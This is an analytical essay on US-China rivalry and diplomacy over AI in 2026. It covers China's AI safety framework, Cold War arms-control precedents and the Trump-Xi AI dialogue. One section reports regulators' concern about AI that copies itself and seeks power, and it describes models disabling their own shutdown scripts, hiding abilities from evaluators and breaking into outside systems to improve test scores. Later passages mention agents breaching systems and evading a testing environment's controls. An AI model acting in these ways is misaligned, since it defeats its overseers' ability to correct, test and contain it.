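Janes, which covers defence, reports that China's new five-year plan prioritises the military's shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, which uses more AI and autonomous systems. The Straits Times reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. These reports are good evidence that China wants AI for war. The Pentagon wants it too, and neither military needs AGI to operate drone swarms.

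The planners are also open about wanting AI for policing. They list "public security management" and "cyberspace governance" among its uses and promise better "monitoring and early warning". In the same chapter they promise public services that identify what people need before they ask, and a system that can do that could probably also predict who might protest.

In China, AI safety and censorship overlap. TC260, a national standards committee that works under the internet regulator, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* as guidance in 2026. The framework treats a chatbot tricked into producing "illegal information" as a safety failure. Chinese law makes some political speech illegal, so part of this safety work is censorship. The same is true of the chatbot tests China has required since 2023.

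### What Chinese regulators fear

Besides speech, the framework covers the risk of losing control of AI. In the first version, in 2024, regulators wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself and sought power. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in its intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In 2026 they warned that AI already showed signs of accelerating its own development, and that its speed and direction might escape human control.

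It also describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke into outside systems to get better test scores. The last behavior closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, though the committee does not name anyone involved.

The committee also calls innovation the "first priority", and its framework is guidance rather than law. Firmer rules may follow, since Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

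This poses a problem for both sides of the argument about China. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing would never slow down for safety. But officials who worry about AI that improves itself evidently think very powerful AI is possible, so the 2025 finding that most influential Chinese advisers doubted AGI was imminent may be going out of date. The framework is better evidence of what technical experts think than of what the leadership thinks, since Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the previous version as setting out how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", but few leaders would dispute that.

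The committee also lists export controls as an AI safety risk, and accuses "certain countries" of using them to cut off the supply of chips and software. An American could call that a political complaint presented as a safety concern, which is the same criticism Chinese commentators make of Dario Amodei.

### How Beijing reads American aims

On 14 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about Amodei's September essay. He said fear-mongering would only hamper global governance of AI and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He did not address what Amodei had said about autocracy.

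Guo was milder the next day. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". He seems to have accepted much of the American warning but rejected the part about China.

Chinese state media were harsher. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily described calls for restraint from Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their proposal to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. That weekend, China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.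 American officials give similar warnings about the threat Chinese hackers pose to American infrastructure.

These complaints contain at least three claims about America, and the evidence for them differs.

The first claim is that the United States wants to contain China's AI. American officials would dislike the word "contain", but they have restricted chip sales since 2022 and pressed other countries to join in. A spokeswoman for China's Commerce Ministry complained about that pressure in October 2025, and Sinocism's *US "seriously distorts and exaggerates China's measures"?* quotes her at length. The H200 sales show that Washington doesn't pursue containment consistently.

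The second claim is that the United States wants dominance. The White House used that word in the first line of its AI plan, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a clip Hass played on the podcast that he wanted to make sure America kept its lead. The claim accurately describes the stated goal, but the motive is unproven because officials may want a lead for protection.

The third claim, that the safety warnings are a means to hold China back, is much weaker. Slowing American companies would on its own help China catch up. If the warnings were a national strategy, the American government would be expected to embrace them, but President Trump dismissed them as "a hoax". Anthropic and OpenAI also delayed their own work. Chinese commentators have better support for their claim that Amodei's plan would preserve the American lead, since Amodei says this himself.

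Some people in China think the warnings are sincere but premature for their own country. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that worries Americans. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted a need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit from faster development.

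Xu's doubt already looks out of date. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government testing environment. Mint also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, which warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Chinese developers evidently already face these risks at their current pace.

Edelman thinks that in the United States the race is mostly a justification that people add to policies they already favour, and that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China". On this view, Chinese leaders take the competition more seriously than Americans do. He gives little evidence for the comparison, but it is a useful warning against assuming that Americans are more determined because they talk about the race more.

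### Three claims about the CCP

People who describe China's government as hostile often run together three claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Best evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It is repressive at home | Surveillance in Xinjiang, political tests for chatbots, plans to use AI in policing | Very little |
| It seeks dominance abroad | Ambitions to lead in technology, use of mineral exports as leverage, military AI | Leading a market isn't ruling a region |
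| It is racing to AGI | A phrase in the five-year plan, the aims of some companies | Limits on H200 imports, free release of models, spending on wide use |

The first claim is well supported. Overturning it would require evidence of Chinese courts or journalists stopping the police from using AI against critics, and there is no sign of that in China's plans.

The second claim is harder to judge. American Affairs calls Beijing's wish for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute", although it thinks Beijing measures success differently from Americans. Guo, of the Foreign Ministry, said in March 2025 that China had "no intention of surpassing or replacing any country", according to People's Daily's *China urges U.S. not to project its hegemonic logic onto China* (2025). About six weeks earlier, Xinhua had celebrated R1 for putting China in the lead with America following. That makes the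 denial less credible, but boasting about a chatbot doesn't amount to announcing a plan to dominate the world.

China's conduct is better evidence of what it wants. In 2025 it used its control of critical minerals as leverage in a tariff dispute, so it is willing to exploit other countries' dependence. But it was responding to American tariffs, and a country that mainly wanted security might have done the same. The claim that China wants more than security would be stronger if Beijing cut off a small country's access to Chinese AI to win an unrelated dispute, and weaker if China gained a clear lead in AI and still accepted outside checks on its military use of the technology.

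The third claim is the weakest at present, at least as it applies to the government. It would become much more plausible if Beijing directed the country's chips to one or two laboratories, stopped companies from releasing their best models, or moved from feasibility studies to building enormous training clusters. China could keep a project secret for a while, but the project would compete with Chinese companies for chips they are already short of.

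Someone who believes all three claims should still be less sure that all of them are true than that any one of them is. Suppose an official thinks the first is 95% likely, the second 50% and the third 20%. The chance that all three are true can't be higher than 20%, however vivid the evidence for the first.

The claims also support different policies. A government might block sales of surveillance equipment because of the first claim and restrict advanced chips because of the second. Only the third gives much reason to hurry towards AGI, and then only if hurrying would work and its dangers are smaller than those it would prevent. Amodei relies mainly on the first two claims, so he can support both chip controls and slower development.

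Beijing's view of American intentions needs the same scrutiny. Many American companies say they are racing to build AGI, and the American government wants to stay ahead, but neither fact shows that the United States would use AGI to overthrow the CCP. Chinese officials would have more reason to believe it would if Washington took control of the leading laboratories for military purposes, and less reason if it kept the companies under civilian rules and enforced those rules even against its own interests.

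## Agreements between states that condemn each other's values

The United States and China don't have to settle what the other wants before they can make agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements for decades while each called the other's system illegitimate. Hostile framing therefore doesn't rule out agreements, but it could delay them, narrow them or prevent some. Two Cold War treaties help test whether it does, because each followed a change of tone by an American president.

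### Kennedy and the test ban

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy said Americans should re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He warned against seeing only a distorted picture of the other side and praised the achievements of the Russian people. He also announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet in Moscow to discuss a nuclear test ban, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

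The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of his theory that one side can begin to reduce tension with small, mostly symbolic gestures, without a prior bargain. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), he wrote that Soviet newspapers responded by printing the speech, and that Nikita Khrushchev welcomed it and said he had stopped producing strategic bombers. Etzioni conceded that the Soviet Union was probably about to phase those bombers out anyway.

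The order of events weakens Etzioni's case. Khrushchev had agreed to receive the negotiators before Kennedy spoke, which is why Kennedy could announce the talks. Both leaders had other reasons to want a treaty. They had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October, both countries had just finished large series of tests, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which had not yet tested a bomb and opposed the ban.

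The Cuban missile crisis can't fully explain the 1963 test ban treaty, because the talks stayed stuck for months after it. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year to check whether suspicious tremors were underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The negotiators avoided this dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, since each country could detect the other kinds from outside the other's territory. Moscow had rejected a similar partial ban in August 1962, and Kennedy's June 1963 speech may have helped change Khrushchev's mind. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, though he had good reason to flatter Harriman.

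Kennedy's tone was also less conciliatory than people remember. In the same speech, he called communism "profoundly repugnant" and blamed most of the world's tension on the communist drive to impose their system on others. On 26 June, in West Berlin, he mocked people who thought the West could work with the communists. Six days later, Khrushchev accepted a partial test ban in a speech in East Berlin.

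Kennedy argued that even very hostile nations keep the treaties that serve their interests. In terms of the stag hunt, he still thought it would be terrible to lose to the Soviet Union, but he raised his estimate of *p*, the chance that it would cooperate. A speaker can condemn a government's values without lowering *p*, and the critics' argument about failed agreements is mostly about *p*.

### Reagan and the missiles in Europe

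President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" on 8 March 1983. On 8 December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

Reagan changed his tone in a televised address on 16 January 1984. He spoke of common interests and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally. He did not retract his criticism of the Soviet system, but said the two countries could still deal with each other. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that his policy changed around this time, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, and that the war scare of 1983 contributed to the change.

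Reagan's admirers often credit his firmness instead. In November 1981 he offered to cancel the missiles the United States planned to station in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Moscow refused, but the 1987 treaty came close to that offer, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. But firmness at first made agreement less likely. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when the American missiles began to arrive in West Germany in November 1983.

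The softer tone had modest results before Gorbachev. The two governments agreed to improve their hotline in July 1984 and to restart arms talks in January 1985. But no missile treaty was close when Gorbachev took over that March. He then accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, including intrusive inspections. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that Reagan limit his planned missile defences as a condition for a missile treaty.

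Gorbachev's arrival fits the timing best. He wanted to cut military spending, so he might have made the same offers to a president who still called the Soviet Union an evil empire. But he and Reagan had to meet several times to reach the treaty, and Gorbachev would have found those meetings harder to justify at home if Reagan had kept insulting his country.

The United States and the Soviet Union still reached smaller agreements while condemning each other's values. In February 1983 Reagan privately asked the Soviet ambassador to help some Pentecostal Christians who had taken refuge in the American embassy in Moscow. The Soviet government let them emigrate within months, even though Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March. In August the two countries signed a five-year grain agreement. When the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks that November, it gave the deployment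 of American missiles in Western Europe as its reason, rather than Reagan's rhetoric.

The INF Treaty relied on inspection, so it also did not require the two sides to think well of each other. Inspectors visited missile bases, and each country stationed a team outside one of the other's missile factories.

### When a phrase seems to have done damage

Both treaties succeeded, so they can't show how many agreements hostile words prevented. The critics have a better example in Iran. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American diplomat Ryan Crocker met Iranian officials in secret to discuss Afghanistan, where both countries wanted to defeat the Taliban. In January 2002 President George W. Bush described Iran, Iraq and North Korea as an "axis of evil". Crocker told the New Yorker in 2013 that his Iranian counterpart complained that the speech had badly damaged him at home. Crocker believed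 that without the speech, the two countries might have cooperated much more widely.

This account comes from a diplomat who was present, and it describes the same mechanism as the Chinese participant's complaint in Shanghai about America's AI plan. But it is one person's recollection, eleven years later. Earlier that month, Israel had seized a ship carrying weapons that Israeli and American officials traced to Iran, which gave Washington another reason to turn against the talks. American and Iranian officials kept meeting until May 2003, so the phrase did not end the contacts, although it may have made them less useful.

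### Selling a deal at home

A hostile record can also help a leader who wants an agreement by protecting him from accusations of weakness. Some conservatives compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain for signing the INF Treaty, but the Senate approved it 93 to 5. Kennedy had just faced down Khrushchev over Cuba, and he also promised his generals that underground tests would continue. The Senate approved his test ban treaty 80 to 19.

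Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), a set of survey experiments. They found that hawkish leaders had an advantage with the public when they sought better relations with an enemy, partly because voters had more confidence in a hawk's judgement that the attempt was wise.

Suppose half of all possible agreements with a rival are good for the country, and that a dove would sign 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, while a hawk would sign 50% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. A voter who knows only who signed an agreement should think it 60% likely to be good if a dove signed it and 91% likely if a hawk did.

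Voters are easier to persuade when the hawk signs an agreement, but he turns down half the good ones. Whether his hostility helps therefore depends on how sceptical the voters are. If they must be 75% confident that an agreement is good, they reject everything the dove signs, and only the hawk can get one approved. If 55% is enough, the dove gets almost twice as many good agreements approved as the hawk does, along with many bad ones.

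This advantage comes from a leader's whole record, not just from speeches: Reagan had also expanded the armed forces. It also works only at home, and the same words that reassure American senators may make it harder for a Chinese official to defend the agreement in Beijing.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". AI also came up at that meeting. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for the first official US-China dialogue on AI under Trump.

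Before the second summit, in Washington that September, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). They then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, so the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

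The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also claimed the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. China kept the word "AI" in its statement, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement caused no delay, and each government had a text it could show at home.

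Trump's language was still competitive. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up". He made a claim about Chinese aims but said nothing about Chinese values.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 17 November, with the dialogue's next session still due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

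On 16 November the United States tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a brief hug, and Trump called Xi "my friend".

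The official accounts of the autumn talks overlap but don't match:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control | Humans must be involved in military decisions that AI makes | AI must always remain under human control |
| Chip controls, after Shenzhen | Bessent defended them | Not in the statement on the meeting |

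Bessent made the American statement on human control in a television interview on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes the Chinese statement to Xi and does not mention military decisions.

Neither government put the military agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. Bessent's version covers far more weapons but is much less firm. It would also be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it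 without thinking.

In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against them. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump announced "joint guardrails" that day and also said "whoever wins SI wins". So far, competitive language has not stopped the two governments from making modest promises.

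### Who blames the rhetoric

The claim that hostile talk hinders cooperation on AI comes mainly from Chinese officials. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun made it when asked about Amodei's September essay, but two weeks later he called the new AI dialogue with the US an "important pathway", as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. He has not named a proposal that failed because of anything Americans said.

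Chinese commentators also gave the American offer to talk a hostile interpretation, but Beijing accepted the offer. According to Asia Times, the commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the AI race.

Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that relations should not become "hostage" to domestic politics and that anti-China sentiment could return in Washington. At the time, American newspapers were heavily covering the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Zhu's warning is reasonable, but it is a forecast and does not show that rhetoric has already harmed the talks.

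American specialists mostly point to other obstacles. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in capability to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, lists practical problems. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. They would also need technical staff and a way to protect sensitive information.

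China's past conduct suggests that actions matter more to it than words. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, though that could have been a pretext.

The 2026 talks are a poor test of whether condemning a rival's values blocks agreement, because Trump barely condemned China's. He praised Xi, and the harshest language about the CCP came from others, such as Dario Amodei. The talks do show that warmth between leaders isn't enough, since three friendly meetings in seven months produced no inspections and no limit on how either country develops AI. But the INF talks took six years, so the lack of a treaty by November is hardly surprising.

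### What would count as evidence

The first Cold War agreements suggest what might come next. The 1963 hotline needed no inspections, and the test ban covered only what each side could detect from outside. An incident channel could likewise start by covering AI agents that break into computers in the other country, because the victim has some chance of noticing if the other government failed to warn it. Bessent has also mentioned, as a subject for the talks, the spread of biological weapons to non-state groups, which both governments fear whatever they think of each other.

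The critics' case would be weaker if the two countries staffed the channel, agreed on a threshold and reported a real incident through the channel while American officials loudly condemned the CCP. A collapse over access to secret data while the leaders were still on friendly terms would also weaken it.

A single result would not show whether the critics are right. Suppose hostile talk cuts the chance that a channel works from 60% to 30% if the critics are right, and leaves it at 60% if they are wrong. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that the critics are right should lower it to 33% after seeing the channel work amid hostile talk. Seeing it fail should raise that probability to only 64%, because the channel had a 40% chance of failing even if the critics are wrong.

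The critics would have strong evidence if Beijing dropped an agreed text after an American speech about Chinese values, while the chip controls and the gap between the two countries' models stayed the same. The evidence would be stronger if Beijing accepted the same text once the tone improved. If Beijing instead suspends the dialogue over the chip controls of 16 November, that will be evidence about chip controls, even if Chinese officials also complain about American rhetoric.
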